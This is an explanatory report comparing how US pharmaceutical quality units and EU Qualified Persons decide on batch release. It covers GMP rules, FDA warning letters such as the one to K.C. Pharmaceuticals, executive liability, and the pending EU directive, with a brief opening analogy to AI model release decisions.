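# US pharmaceutical quality units and executive liability compared with the EU's Qualified Person

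## How a batch of medicine is released and who answers for it

Drug companies make medicines in batches, and someone has to decide whether each batch is fit to sell. In the United States, a department of the manufacturer called the quality unit decides. In the European Union, a named professional called the Qualified Person (QP) must certify every batch. In both systems, the company pays the people who judge its product. Governments write the standards, inspect the factories and punish violations, but for most medicines no official examines the individual batch before patients take it. Both systems therefore depend on someone inside the company being able to stop its product, often at considerable cost to the company. AI developers are in a similar position when they decide whether a model is ready for release, so the record of the two systems is of some interest outside pharmacy.

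### Why testing the product is not enough

A batch is a specific quantity of a drug that the maker intends to be uniform and produces under a single manufacturing order, according to *Definitions* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, gives the example in *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Testing destroys the tablets, so a manufacturer can test only a sample of a batch it intends to sell.

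Testing a small sample can easily miss contamination. American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* quotes a calculation from FDA's 2004 guidance on sterile drugs. If ten vials in a batch of 10,000 (0.1 per cent) are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, there is about a 98 per cent chance that all 20 are clean (0.999 to the power of 20) and the batch passes. Even with one vial in ten contaminated, the same test misses the problem about 12 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten bad vials in the first example, the laboratory would need to open roughly 2,600 of the 10,000. It would need to open 9,991 to be certain of finding one.

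Regulators therefore control the manufacturing as well as the product. Twenty clean vials are decent evidence about the other 9,980 if every step ran as planned, because the same process produced them all, but they are very weak evidence if a filter failed halfway through the run. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally required standards for making and testing medicines. It covers premises, equipment, training, written procedures and laboratories, and it requires the company to investigate any deviation from the approved process or method. The US version is called "current" GMP, or CGMP, because companies have to keep up with the technology.

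According to GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012), the idea that testing finished products was not enough began to grow in the 1970s, after a series of contaminations in bottles of large-volume injectable fluids. The draft of FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on process validation, which the agency finalised in 2011, treats it as a basic principle that inspection and testing alone cannot adequately assure quality.

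Under US law, a drug made in breach of CGMP is "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. FDA can ask a court to let officials seize it, or to order the company to stop violating CGMP, without direct evidence of a defect. Yet the agency usually advises patients who are already taking such a medicine to continue, since stopping could seriously harm them. The law regulates the manufacturing process because inspectors can check it, whereas sampling cannot show that every tablet is good. As a result, the hard release decisions often concern a batch that has passed all its tests but has a problem in its manufacturing history.

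### The path of a batch

The company holds the ingredients for a batch of tablets while the laboratory tests samples of them. Operators then weigh and blend the ingredients, press the blend into tablets, and coat and pack them, recording each step and its result as they go. A second person checks any step that depends on human judgement. FDA kept that check in its 1978 manufacturing rule, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, despite comments that close supervision would stifle morale. Staff also compare the actual yield with the theoretical one. If the ingredients should have produced 2 million tablets and the packing line counts 1.8 million, the company has to find out what happened to the other 200,000.

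Samples of the finished product then go to the laboratory, and the paperwork goes to the quality staff. Under US regulations, which FDA reproduces in its 2004 guidance on sterile drugs, a batch can be released only after the laboratory finds that it meets its specifications and the quality unit reviews all its production and control records. Any unexplained discrepancy must be thoroughly investigated, and the investigation must extend to other batches that may share the fault. The European sequence is much the same. Under *Annex 16* (2015), the European Commission's guideline on batch release, the batch is checked, certified by a QP and then transferred to saleable stock. It stays in quarantine until the QP has certified it.

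The most important decision comes between the record review and the transfer to saleable stock, because this is the last point at which a refusal keeps the whole batch away from patients. The American quality unit may also reject ingredients, containers, labels and partly finished product earlier, under the eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*. After release, the company has to get the batch back from wholesalers and pharmacies through a recall. FDA generally cannot force a recall, but it can ask for one, warn the public, and seize the drug if the company refuses.

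### What it costs to say no

Sometimes a batch is held in the warehouse during an investigation, and sometimes it is rejected. Rejected material need not be destroyed; FDA explained in 1978 that a company may reprocess it, return it to the supplier or divert it to another acceptable use.

Suppose, using invented prices, that FDA's 2 million tablets cost 5 cents each to make and sell for 25 cents. If the company destroys the batch and has spare capacity, it can make the tablets again, and the refusal costs it about $100,000. If the plant is already at full capacity, the company can't replace the tablets and loses the full $500,000 of sales. The company also has a duty to look at related batches, so the person deciding whether to open an investigation knows that an honest investigation of one batch can put ten others in doubt.

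These losses fall on different departments. Production misses its target and has to use the line for a repeat run. Finance writes off the stock. Sales has to tell a hospital or wholesaler that its order is late, and may lose the contract. Senior executives see lower revenue for the quarter, and where bonuses depend on output or sales, a held batch reduces several people's pay. The person who refused the batch has no sales figure to offset these losses. If the refusal was right, it spared some patients harm, but those patients never learn of it.

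Most refusals to release a batch will also look unnecessary in hindsight. If a deviation has a one in a hundred chance of hurting anybody, the company could have released the batch without harm 99 times out of 100, and everyone on site can work this out.

Rabus (2020), in *The QP should decide or "lessons learned"*, recorded a discussion at a 2019 industry conference between company experts, a GMP inspector and an audience of practitioners. Asked how a QP can deal with pressure from management, participants replied that pressure also comes from packaging, the laboratory and logistics, often from all sides at once. They advised asking for more data, so that colleagues can follow the reasoning, and writing the QP's independence into the job description, though they conceded that such a clause does not remove the pressure. These are anecdotes from a single discussion, but they are what one would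 expect if each department bears its own share of the cost.

Pressure to release a batch can come from the risk of a shortage as well as from money, because refusing a batch of a medicine that has no substitute can leave patients untreated. The European QP Association, a professional body, asked almost 1,800 members what they would do if inspectors had declared a site in the manufacturing chain non-compliant with GMP, and 413 replied. In the *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues*, 44 per cent of respondents were prepared to certify a batch anyway to avoid a shortage. The figure rose to 60 per cent for a critical medicine, roughly one that treats a grave condition and has no appropriate alternative. More than 90 per cent thought they would need to contact the authorities first.

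Fewer than a quarter of the members answered, and what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they actually do. But the answers don't fit the idea that conscientious people refuse to release a batch and greedy ones release it. They also suggest that a company can give a reluctant QP a respectable reason to release a batch by citing a shortage, whether or not the shortage is real.

### Where the two systems came from

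According to an FDA article for consumers, the agency had no authority to enforce good manufacturing processes before 1962. Congress changed that after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The harm came from the drug itself rather than from faulty manufacturing, and the best-known reform required companies to prove that new drugs work. But section 101 of the *Drug Amendments of 1962* also made a drug adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it did not conform to current good manufacturing practice (GMP). FDA issued its first GMP regulations in 1963, updated them in 1971 and rewrote them in the 1978 rule, which took effect in March 1979.

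In the United States, a department decides whether to release a batch. Every manufacturer must have a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject, but FDA lets companies organise it as they like, and in a very small firm one person can be the whole unit. One of the 168 respondents to the proposed rule objected that management could place the unit under production, creating a conflict of interest. FDA replied that nothing in the rule subordinated the unit's authority to any other department, but that it would not dictate a company's structure. Another comment asked FDA to make individuals responsible for certification. FDA declined, saying that the unit's approval was enough and that individual responsibilities "should be left to the discretion of management". Personal liability in American law comes instead from the Park doctrine, under which a court can convict an executive who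 had the authority to prevent or correct a violation, even one who did not know of it.

Europe had made the opposite choice three years earlier, partly because the members of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the EU, wanted medicines to cross borders without each country repeating the last one's checks. The Council of the European Communities' *Second Council Directive of 20 May 1975* (1975), numbered 75/319/EEC, obliged every manufacturer to have at least one QP permanently at its disposal. The QP had to hold specified qualifications and to certify in a register that each batch complied with the law and with its marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell, which fixes how the company must make and test the medicine. A batch already checked in one member state could enter another without a repeat of those checks if it came with control reports signed by a QP,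 so the QP had to be someone a foreign regulator could trust. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) absorbed the 1975 text and remains in force, as amended. In Annex 16, the European Commission makes the QP responsible for each batch but puts ultimate responsibility for a medicine over its lifetime on the holder of the marketing authorisation.

Governments can also certify batches themselves. The United States once required official certification for each batch of some antibiotics, and in 1962 Congress extended the requirement to all antibiotics for human use. Officials considering an exemption had to take into account whether the maker had produced fifty consecutive compliant batches within eighteen months. EU law still provides for official release of certain blood and immunological products, in addition to the QP's certification. For most medicines, though,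 the manufacturer decides whether to release a batch.

### Five questions to ask of every case

Formal authority to refuse to release a batch can have little effect when a customer is waiting. Whether it had an effect in a particular case depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who could refuse? Formally this is the quality unit or the QP. But the first person to notice a problem is often an analyst or a machine operator with no power over release, so it matters whether the news reached somebody who had that power.

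2. Who could overrule the refusal? FDA gave the quality unit the final word in 1978 and left its place in the hierarchy to management, which may be the same people who want the batch sold. In the EU only a QP can certify, but a company that employs several may be able to find one who takes a milder view.

3. Who could remove the person who refused? Usually the employer, in both systems. The Council of the European Communities added a small tripwire in 1975: a manufacturer that unexpectedly replaces its QP must tell the authority immediately. The American rule on the quality unit contains no such duty.

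4. What did each person stand to lose by yielding, and what by refusing? A refusal can cost someone a bonus, a promotion or a job. A QP who yields risks suspension and personal liability, although the participants whom Rabus recorded agreed that private-law claims against QPs succeed or even arise "very, very rarely". The question applies equally to the executives who lean on the QP or the quality unit, since they have their own bonuses and, in the United States, their own exposure to prosecution.

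5. How likely was it that anyone outside would find out? Inspectors can read the records, and a QP's register must stay available to them for at least five years. FDA also relies on reports of defective products from the public and the industry, but patients usually cannot tell by sight, smell or touch whether a medicine is sound. A heavy penalty that nobody expects to suffer weighs very little against an order due this week.

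## The American quality unit and the warning letters that enforce its duties

An American quality unit gets its power to reject a batch from 21 CFR 211.22, a four-paragraph section of the Code of Federal Regulations that applies to firms of every size. When FDA finds that a manufacturer has seriously breached this section or related rules, it usually sends the company a warning letter and publishes it. The letter lists significant violations and asks the company to correct them.

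### What 211.22 and its neighbours require

Paragraph (a), in the eCFR's current text, gives the quality unit the responsibility and authority to approve or reject everything from incoming ingredients to the finished medicine. The unit also has authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated. If a company hires another firm to make, pack or store its medicine, the company's own quality unit must still approve or reject the product.

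Paragraph (b) requires adequate laboratories to be "available" to the unit, wording that allows the use of an outside laboratory. Paragraph (c) makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Without this rule, a production manager whose batches kept failing an impurity limit of 0.5 per cent could try to raise the limit to 0.7 per cent so that they all passed. Paragraph (d), which inspectors cite more often than any other drug manufacturing rule, requires the company to write down the unit's responsibilities and procedures and to follow them.

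The unit's work also depends on several neighbouring rules. Section 211.25 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the company to employ enough qualified people, each with sufficient "education, training, and experience, or any combination thereof" for their assigned functions. Section 211.165 requires laboratory tests before release for the identity and strength of every active ingredient, and the company must reject a batch that fails.

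The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* covers the quality unit's review of batch records. It also requires discrepancies to be investigated, even if the batch is already on sale, and a yield outside the set limits is enough to trigger an investigation.

These rules leave the unit with less discretion than paragraph (a) suggests. It can't lawfully release a batch that fails its specifications, so its judgement matters mainly for batches that pass every test but have something odd in their records.

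Section 211.180(f) requires companies to have a procedure for notifying their responsible officials in writing about recalls, FDA inspection findings, FDA regulatory actions over GMP, and investigations of complaints, returned medicines and salvaged stock. The list omits investigations of failed batches under 211.192. This rule therefore doesn't require companies to tell executives about a failed batch, even when they must report the investigation of a patient's complaint that resulted from it.

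### What the rule omits

The regulations define the quality unit as any person or organisational element that the firm designates for the job. Section 211.22 does not require the firm to name the individual who releases a batch. That individual needs no licence, so no professional body can revoke it over a bad decision or support the individual in making a good one.

The rule also contains no protection against dismissal, and most American employees work "at will", meaning that their employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. The rule does not specify a reporting line either, so the head of quality may report to a plant manager who would miss an output target if a batch were held.

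FDA tried to fill part of this gap with advice. In its *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), the agency normally expects the quality, manufacturing and development units to "remain independent". In very limited circumstances, one person can do both production and quality work, and FDA then recommends that another qualified person from outside production periodically review the quality work. FDA added that exception late, and Joe Famulare, an FDA compliance official, explained in BioPharm International's *Manufacturing quality systems guidance spurs improvement* that the agency had wanted to strike a balance because the GMP rules emphasize a separate unit.

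The guidance covers senior managers in more detail. They should commit the necessary resources, review the quality system on a schedule, and make sure departments share bad news. Quality departments "normally have equal standing" with others. But FDA states at the start that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and the document's table of the regulations behind each element of a good quality system lists none for "Leadership."

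ICH Q10, a 2008 guideline from an international body of drug regulators and industry associations, similarly gives senior management ultimate responsibility for an effective quality system and asks for a process that escalates quality problems to the right level. It largely defers to regional regulations on independence and describes them as requiring an independent quality unit, though the word "independent" does not appear in 211.22. FDA still refers companies to both documents, as it did in *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter to an Illinois manufacturer.

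An executive who understaffs the quality unit or puts it under production goes against FDA's advice but doesn't necessarily break a specific rule. FDA generally has to wait until the arrangement leads to a violation it can cite.

### From inspection to warning letter

FDA carried out about 1,900 drug inspections in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025*. Inspectors read records and watch people work. FDA investigator Simone Pitts told a conference that she favours "camping out" beside a process, because staff start on their best behaviour, then forget and return to their normal routine, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*.

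At the end of the visit, inspectors who have found problems give management a Form 483, a list of their observations. The company does not have to answer it, and in draft guidance on such replies, FDA (2026) addresses manufacturers "who choose to respond". Most have good reason to respond, because under FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), the agency generally should not send a warning letter if the company has already corrected the violations adequately. A promise to correct them usually isn't enough to prevent a letter.

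FDA's drug centre must agree to any warning letter about CGMP at a plant it regulates. FDA addresses the letter to the highest corporate official it can identify and sends a copy to the highest official at the plant. It wants top management to understand how serious the violations are and to pay to correct them. The letter also establishes "prior notice", which helps the agency if it later goes to court, although a prosecution under the Park doctrine does not require it.

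The company usually has 15 working days to reply. FDA's manual describes the letter as "informal and advisory" because it does not commit the agency to any further action, and FDA maintains that a company can't sue over it. But FDA can then hold up new drug applications that list the plant and refuse the certificates the company needs for exports, and other federal agencies can take the violations into account when awarding contracts.

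FDA's threat to withhold approvals is serious for a company waiting for approval of a valuable new product, which can lose a great deal from a delay. Many over-the-counter medicines need no individual approval because they follow standard conditions that FDA has already set, so the threat means little to a firm that sells only these.

Foreign plants also face import alerts, which list companies or products whose shipments FDA staff may detain at the border without physically examining them. FDA does not have to visit the plant first. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 22 letters that followed a request for records, and in 20 of them FDA stated that the firm was on an import alert. One of the other two firms was in Puerto Rico, so its goods were not imports. FDA generally needs a court order or a consent decree to stop a domestic plant's sales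 for any length of time.

In principle, a warning letter ends with a close-out letter. According to FDA's *About Warning and Close-Out Letters*, the agency issues one only after the company has made its corrections and FDA has verified them, usually by inspecting again. Li and Gibbs (2025), in *Inside Warning Letters*, reviewed 3,678 warning letters issued since January 2020 and found close-outs for only 11.7 per cent of them, after an average of 486 days. FDA had sent the warning letters an average of 124 days after the inspection or other review that prompted them.

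Those averages cover everything FDA regulates, and its tobacco centre issued a third of the letters, so the averages are only a rough guide to drug plants. Recent letters have also had little time to reach close-out. Even so, warning letters appear to be a slow sanction. The inspection may come a year or more after a doubtful release, and the letter some months after that.

### K.C. Pharmaceuticals keeps releasing

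K.C. Pharmaceuticals of Pomona, California, makes sterile over-the-counter medicines. FDA's warning letter to the company, *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), is dated 12 August. The agency blacked out the type of product in the published version, but one ingredient it named, naphazoline, is a decongestant used in eye drops.

The company filled its containers aseptically, meaning it relied on keeping microbes out during filling. Manufacturers check such a line with a media fill, in which operators run the line with nutrient broth in place of the drug, then keep the filled containers warm and look for growth. Any growth means the line may also be letting microbes into the drug. Sampling finished vials is very unlikely to catch rare contamination, so a failed media fill is one of the clearest warnings a sterile plant can get.

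K.C.'s media fills failed on 21 June, 4 September and 4 November 2024, and others were inconclusive, but the company kept making and releasing medicines. FDA found that the company's investigations were late and inadequate, and that the evidence did not support the causes the company gave. In January 2026, inspectors saw operators putting their upper bodies into the zone that has to stay cleanest, and shorter operators opening the protective barrier to reach difficult spots.

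The inspection ended on 13 February. Five days later, almost twenty months after the first failed media fill, the company began recalling every commercial product it had made between 27 March and 7 November 2024. It also agreed to suspend production of those products.

FDA charged the quality unit under paragraph (d), which covers written procedures. Some stability tests, which check that a medicine lasts until its expiry date, had not taken place or were the wrong tests. The company had also based its complaint investigations on which client was involved instead of how severe the complaint was, an unusually direct sign of commercial influence. Under a separate heading, FDA wrote that the plant's inspection history showed a unit "not able to fully exercise its authority and/or responsibilities".

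The letter does not identify who released the batches or indicate whether anyone objected. The company promised to improve how its quality unit escalates problems "to ensure proper awareness", which hints that news of problems had not been reaching the right people. But the unit may instead have known about the failures and approved the batches anyway, or it may have objected and been overruled. The right remedy depends on which of these happened, since better reporting would help a unit that didn't know about the failures but not one that management had overruled. FDA asked for an independent assessment of how often and how thoroughly the unit oversees sterile filling, and the company committed to having a consultant supervise the unit for six months.

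FDA had already sent K.C. a warning letter for similar violations in August 2023. It also held a regulatory meeting with the company in January 2025, two months after the third failed media fill, but K.C. had not completed the commitments it made there. FDA sent a second warning letter 180 days after the inspection ended. The agency's own manual advises against a second warning letter for the same or similar violations, though it allows exceptions, and lists repeated violations among the cases where FDA may go straight to enforcement.

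The recall and the shutdown must have been expensive, but they came in 2026. Whoever was deciding about batches in the summer of 2024 had seen the company receive one warning letter and stay in business.

### How often FDA cites the quality unit

FDA sent 303 warning letters over drugs and biologics in fiscal 2025, and Hartmann and Oestreich analysed 135 that followed an inspection. The equivalent figures for the three previous years were 74, 94 and 111. Section 211.22 is the most frequent citation in their table, appearing in 62 letters.

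The total of 62 comes from adding the 45 letters reported as citing 211.22 to the 17 reported as specifically citing paragraph (a), paragraph (d) or both. That total is right if the 17 are separate letters, as the table implies. If they are among the 45, only 45 letters cite the rule and it drops to fourth place. Also, 16 of the 135 letters concern clinical trials and could not have cited the rule. If 62 is correct, FDA cited the quality unit in 52 per cent of the remaining 119.

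A second count, in *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025), covered 85 letters to drug product manufacturers that FDA posted between 1 January and 9 December 2025. Unlike in the first count, the most frequent citation was 211.84(d)(1), on checking the identity of ingredients, which appeared in 49 letters. The table below compares the two counts.

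| Rule | Subject | Hartmann and Oestreich: letters, out of 135 | Pazhayattil and colleagues: citations in 85 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211.22 | Quality unit | 62 | 54 |
| 211.100(a) | Written production procedures | 51 | 33 |
| 211.84(d)(1) and (2) | Testing of ingredients | 48 | 90 |
| 211.192 | Record review and investigations | 47 | 22 |

The 54 and the 90 in the right-hand column are sums across paragraphs, so one letter can count more than once. The quality unit ranks first or near the top, depending on how the paragraphs are grouped. This continued into 2026. Edwards, in *The FDA Investigator's Lens*, reviewed letters from February to April and described the unit's effectiveness as still a core trigger for enforcement.

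The Form 483 data are more revealing because they break the rule down by paragraph. Pitts reported that paragraph (d) was the most common observation in fiscal 2024, with 184 citations, ahead of failures to investigate under 211.192, with 116. It led again in fiscal 2025, with 243 of 2,837 drug citations, according to GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*. Paragraph (a), which contains the power to approve and reject, is not in the top ten, where the last entry has 44 citations. Inspectors therefore mostly record that the unit's procedures are missing or that staff do not follow them, and far less often that the unit lacks the authority to reject.

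### Do the citations show that the model is weak?

A critic could argue that if the quality unit has failed in about half the plants that receive these letters, a department may be a bad place to put the decision.

The usual reply is that inspectors cite the unit whenever anything else goes wrong. As Pitts put it, "quality touches everything". The regulation supports this, because a unit that must approve every material, procedure and batch has, almost by definition, missed any failure an inspector finds. FDA's draft guidance on responding to a Form 483 reflects the same assumption. According to JD Supra's *FDA issues guidance on responding to Form 483 observations*, the company should explain why its quality unit failed to detect each problem before the inspection.

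FDA's April 2026 letter to Ava is a good example. The company's analysts had been running unofficial tests, which they called trial injections, before the official ones. In one case, unofficial runs gave results outside the specification, a later run passed, and the report included only the passing result. FDA cited the company for incomplete laboratory records. It then cited the quality unit under paragraph (a) and gave three examples: the unsound trial injections, the failure to investigate the bad results, and the lack of a procedure for reviewing the instruments' electronic logs. FDA tied each example to a different regulation. Much of the charge against the quality unit was therefore for laboratory misconduct that FDA had already cited.

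This reply is good as far as the statistics go. We can't learn much about the quality unit in particular from a citation that accompanies almost any serious failure. The sample is also skewed, because FDA writes letters about the plants with the worst findings. Of the 135 letters, 61 went to makers of over-the-counter products, mainly pain-relief creams, hand sanitisers and sunscreens. The letters are therefore weak evidence of how the quality unit fares at a large maker of prescription medicines.

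But the reply only removes a piece of evidence against the model, and double counting doesn't explain another finding in the Ava letter. The company's procedure assigned final approval of finished products to quality assurance and kept it separate from quality control, the laboratory side. Quality control had nevertheless been signing those approvals since at least 2023, which the company attributed to "a temporary period of high turnover". FDA judged the arrangement against the company's procedure because 211.22 does not require the two functions to be separate. The independence of the final check therefore depended on a document that the company had written and could ignore for two years before anyone outside noticed.

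Testing the objection properly would require knowing how often management overrode a quality unit that tried to stop a batch. FDA's wording makes this hard to tell, even in the letters that discuss authority. RAPS's *FDA cites drugmakers and testing lab* quotes a letter in which FDA told a testing laboratory that its quality unit could not use its authority properly "and/or" had not done enough to carry out its duties. The K.C. letter has the same "and/or". The phrase covers both a unit that management prevented from doing its job and a unit that did its job badly, and only the first is a case of commercial pressure defeating the model. Inspectors may often be unable to tell the two apart, because an objection that someone drops after talking to the plant manager may leave no record.

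## The European Qualified Person and the certification of each batch

If a bad batch reaches European patients, an inspector can look up who approved it in the register required by Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people. One purpose of the system, according to the European Commission's Annex 16, is to make the Qualified Persons (QPs) involved easy to identify when something goes wrong. The register holds certifications, but the directive does not require the QP to enter a refusal. If a QP refuses to certify a batch and management gets around the refusal, an inspector may have as much trouble tracing the objection as in an American plant.

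### Who can be a QP

A company needs a manufacturing authorisation to make medicines in the EU or import them from outside, and under Article 41 it must have a QP at its disposal to get one. Article 48 requires the QP's services to be available "permanently and continuously", but it does not require the QP to be separate from the business. An authorisation holder with the right qualifications may personally act as the QP, so the owner of a small firm can certify its batches.

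Under Article 49, a QP normally needs a university degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve subjects, from organic chemistry to toxicology. The QP also needs two years' experience of testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, reduced to one year after a five-year degree and six months after a six-year one. These requirements are stricter than the American ones and probably make a QP harder to replace at short notice than a manager whom the company can choose freely.

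For a batch made in the EU, Article 51 makes the QP responsible for ensuring that the company made and checked it in line with national law and the marketing authorisation. A batch from outside the EU also needs a full set of laboratory tests in a member state, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country.

The directive imposes this duty "without prejudice to his relationship" with the company, so it leaves the employment contract as it was. The company must give the QP the necessary facilities and tell the authority before it changes its QP. But it can dismiss the QP, and the directive's articles on manufacturing contain no provision for a QP dismissed for refusing a batch, so any protection has to come from national employment law.

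Article 52 requires member states to make sure that QPs do their duty, either through administrative measures or by subjecting them to a professional code of conduct. A state may also suspend a QP as soon as administrative or disciplinary proceedings begin, before anyone has established wrongdoing. Suspension seriously threatens the QP's livelihood, and a manufacturer whose only QP is suspended cannot release any batches until it finds another.

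### What a QP can and cannot delegate

One might expect the hard scientific judgements to be the part that a QP has to handle personally. Annex 16 does not work that way. Its section 1.6 lists only three things that the QP must personally ensure before certifying a batch:

- the company's manufacturing authorisation permits the certification;
- the QP has met any additional duties under national law;
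- the register, or an equivalent document, contains the certification.

Section 1.7 lists 21 further matters for which the QP is responsible, though the QP may delegate the work to trained staff or outside parties. Three concern the batch: complete records, test results that meet the specification, and investigations that have gone far enough to support certification. Five concern the plant, including whether staff have the right training and whether the process is still validated, meaning the company has evidence that it reliably gives the intended result. Six cover ingredients and suppliers, and three cover audits, contracts and the other sites involved. The last four cover distribution, packaging safety features, the medicine's stability over time, and complaints or recalls that might cast doubt on the batch.

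A Qualified Person (QP) who certifies several batches a day can't also audit every ingredient supplier and check every entry in every record. The European Commission accepts that QPs will have to rely on the company's quality system, and asks that they have continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". In practice, a European plant also has a quality department that does most of the checking, so the US and EU systems are more alike than the contrast between a department and a person suggests. The EU system adds someone who has to sign for the department's work and remains responsible if it was bad.

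Responsibility can also be split between QPs. Each manufacturing site in the EU must have at least one. If one plant makes the tablets and another packs them, the QP at the first can confirm that its steps complied, and the QP who certifies the finished batch can rely on that confirmation. The sites must agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who assesses the effect of any deviation. For work outside the EU, the certifying QP may rely on third-party audits but should know, before signing, about any audit finding with a critical effect on quality. Each handover saves work, but information about a problem may fail to reach the certifying QP.

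### Certifying a batch after a deviation

A QP can't certify a batch that fails its specification. Section 3 of Annex 16 covers batches that pass their tests although the company departed from GMP or the process in the marketing authorisation. The QP "may consider" certifying such a batch, but only under several conditions.

The deviation has to be unexpected. A company can't plan to skip a step and then ask the QP to overlook it, and a machine's fifth identical failure is hard to call unexpected. The company should investigate thoroughly and correct the root cause. Its risk assessment should find that the potential effect on quality, safety or efficacy is "negligible". The assessment also has to consider whether to add the batch to the company's stability testing programme. For biological medicines, which come from living cells or organisms, it must consider that any change in the process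 can have unexpected effects on patients.

In practice, most of the argument will be about the word "negligible". Annex 16 sets no numerical threshold for it, and two competent QPs could disagree about the same data. But section 3 does not mention the cost of losing the batch, the customer's deadline or a shortage, so none of these can make a significant effect negligible.

### Who else answers for the batch

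Authorisation holders have obligations as well as the QP. The holder of the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for the medicine. The holder of the manufacturing authorisation must follow GMP, employ suitable staff and audit the makers of its active ingredients. It also counts as a producer under EU product liability law, so injured patients can claim damages from it.

The marketing authorisation holder and the manufacturing authorisation holder may be different companies. A firm that owns a medicine often pays a contract manufacturer to make it, and the certifying QP must belong to the manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation. The QP may then face pressure from an employer that is afraid of losing a client.

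The directive's articles on manufacturing impose no personal duties on a chief executive or director as such. A chief executive who pushes a QP to certify a batch risks a personal penalty only if national law provides for one. Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences, for example, allows fines of up to €1 million for company directors who deliberately or negligently fail to supervise their business, if proper supervision would have prevented a crime or made it much harder to commit. The fine is not a criminal conviction, and the authorities have to show at least negligence, which the American Park doctrine does not require.

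### France puts the certifier in top management

France goes further than the directive. Its public health code requires a pharmaceutical company to have a pharmacist among its most senior officers, known as the *pharmacien responsable*, or "responsible pharmacist". In a public limited company, the pharmacist must be the chief executive or a deputy chief executive. The pharmacist performs the QP's function and also oversees advertising, distribution, recalls and the monitoring of side effects. The code makes the pharmacist personally responsible for compliance, alongside the company.

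The French pharmacist has authority over the company's other pharmacists and takes part in management's deliberations when they could affect the pharmacist's duties. For example, the pharmacist should be present when management discusses cutting the laboratory's budget, whereas a QP elsewhere in Europe may hear about the cut after management has decided on it.

The code also requires the pharmacist to tell the other executives about any obstacle. If a management body disagrees with the pharmacist about how to apply rules that protect public health, the pharmacist must inform the head of the French medicines agency, ANSM. Neither the directive nor 211.22 contains such a duty. ANSM can therefore learn of a dispute while the batch is still in the warehouse, instead of reconstructing it from records a year later. The pharmacist can also tell a colleague who wants to settle the matter quietly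 that the law does not allow it.

The French arrangement has two weaknesses. A pharmacist who gives in early has no disagreement to report, so the rule is most useful to someone who was already willing to resist. And a deputy chief executive usually cares about the company's results, and may have a bonus that depends on them. France has given the certifier more power inside the company but less distance from its commercial interests. Whether this is better on balance depends on whether QPs more often fail because management overrules them or because they come to think like managers, which can't be determined from the legal texts.

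### How a European QP can rely on American tests

Repeating the manufacturer's tests on imported batches is expensive for the importer. Article 51(2) can relieve the QP of these tests if the EU has arrangements with the exporting country to ensure that its manufacturers apply equivalent GMP standards and carry out the tests there.

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but its part on GMP had little effect until the two sides revised it in 2017. Each side then assessed the other's inspectors so that it could rely on their inspections instead of sending its own. The waiver for batch tests began in July 2019, after FDA had recognised the authorities of every member state. The importer can use it only for a batch that the manufacturer made and tested in the United States. The manufacturer must also supply a certificate, signed by the person responsible for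 releasing the batch, that the batch meets its European marketing authorisation.

Under the agreement, an individual must therefore sign for tablets that the Ohio plant ships to Germany. For tablets that stay in Ohio, 21 CFR 211.22 requires only a department's approval.

The waiver covers only the tests, so the European QP still has to certify the batch and is still responsible for its compliance with GMP and the marketing authorisation. But the QP now has less independent evidence for that decision. The loss is small for rare contamination, because a second laboratory that tests another 20 vials will probably miss it too. The loss matters more if the manufacturer has invented its results, since a European laboratory would have produced its own results. The agreement relies on FDA's inspectors to catch that kind of fraud.

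### The law that will replace the directive

The European Parliament approved a replacement for Directive 2001/83/EC on 25 November 2026, as part of a wider reform of EU medicines law. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines, identifies the replacement as Directive (EU) 2026/2649, published in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December. The new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028. Member states have to write it into national law, and QPs continue to work under the old rules until the new ones apply.

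In February 2026, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, circulated a compromise text that keeps the QP's core job of certifying each batch in a register. Under the text, member states can still choose between administrative measures and a professional code, and QPs can still rely on tests done in a partner country. The articles on QPs still contain no protection against dismissal.

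The qualification requirements for QPs move to an annex. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a trade article on the provisional deal, says they "do not bring a real relief", which will disappoint companies that struggle to recruit QPs. The compromise text also makes the company and the QP jointly responsible for ensuring that the QP's experience suits the type of product. For example, two years of testing tablets might not prepare someone to certify a cell therapy.

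Under the text, a suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so a QP who works for several companies could not continue certifying one client's batches while suspended over another's.

The largest addition concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which a company carries out some steps at many small sites, such as hospitals, under the control of a central one. The QP at the central site has to supervise the small sites, audit them regularly, including some visits in person, and report changes to the authorities every year. The company must provide resources in proportion to the number of sites and their activity. This arrangement stretches the idea of personal responsibility quite far, because a QP who answers for many sites will depend even more on other people's reports than one who answers for a single factory.

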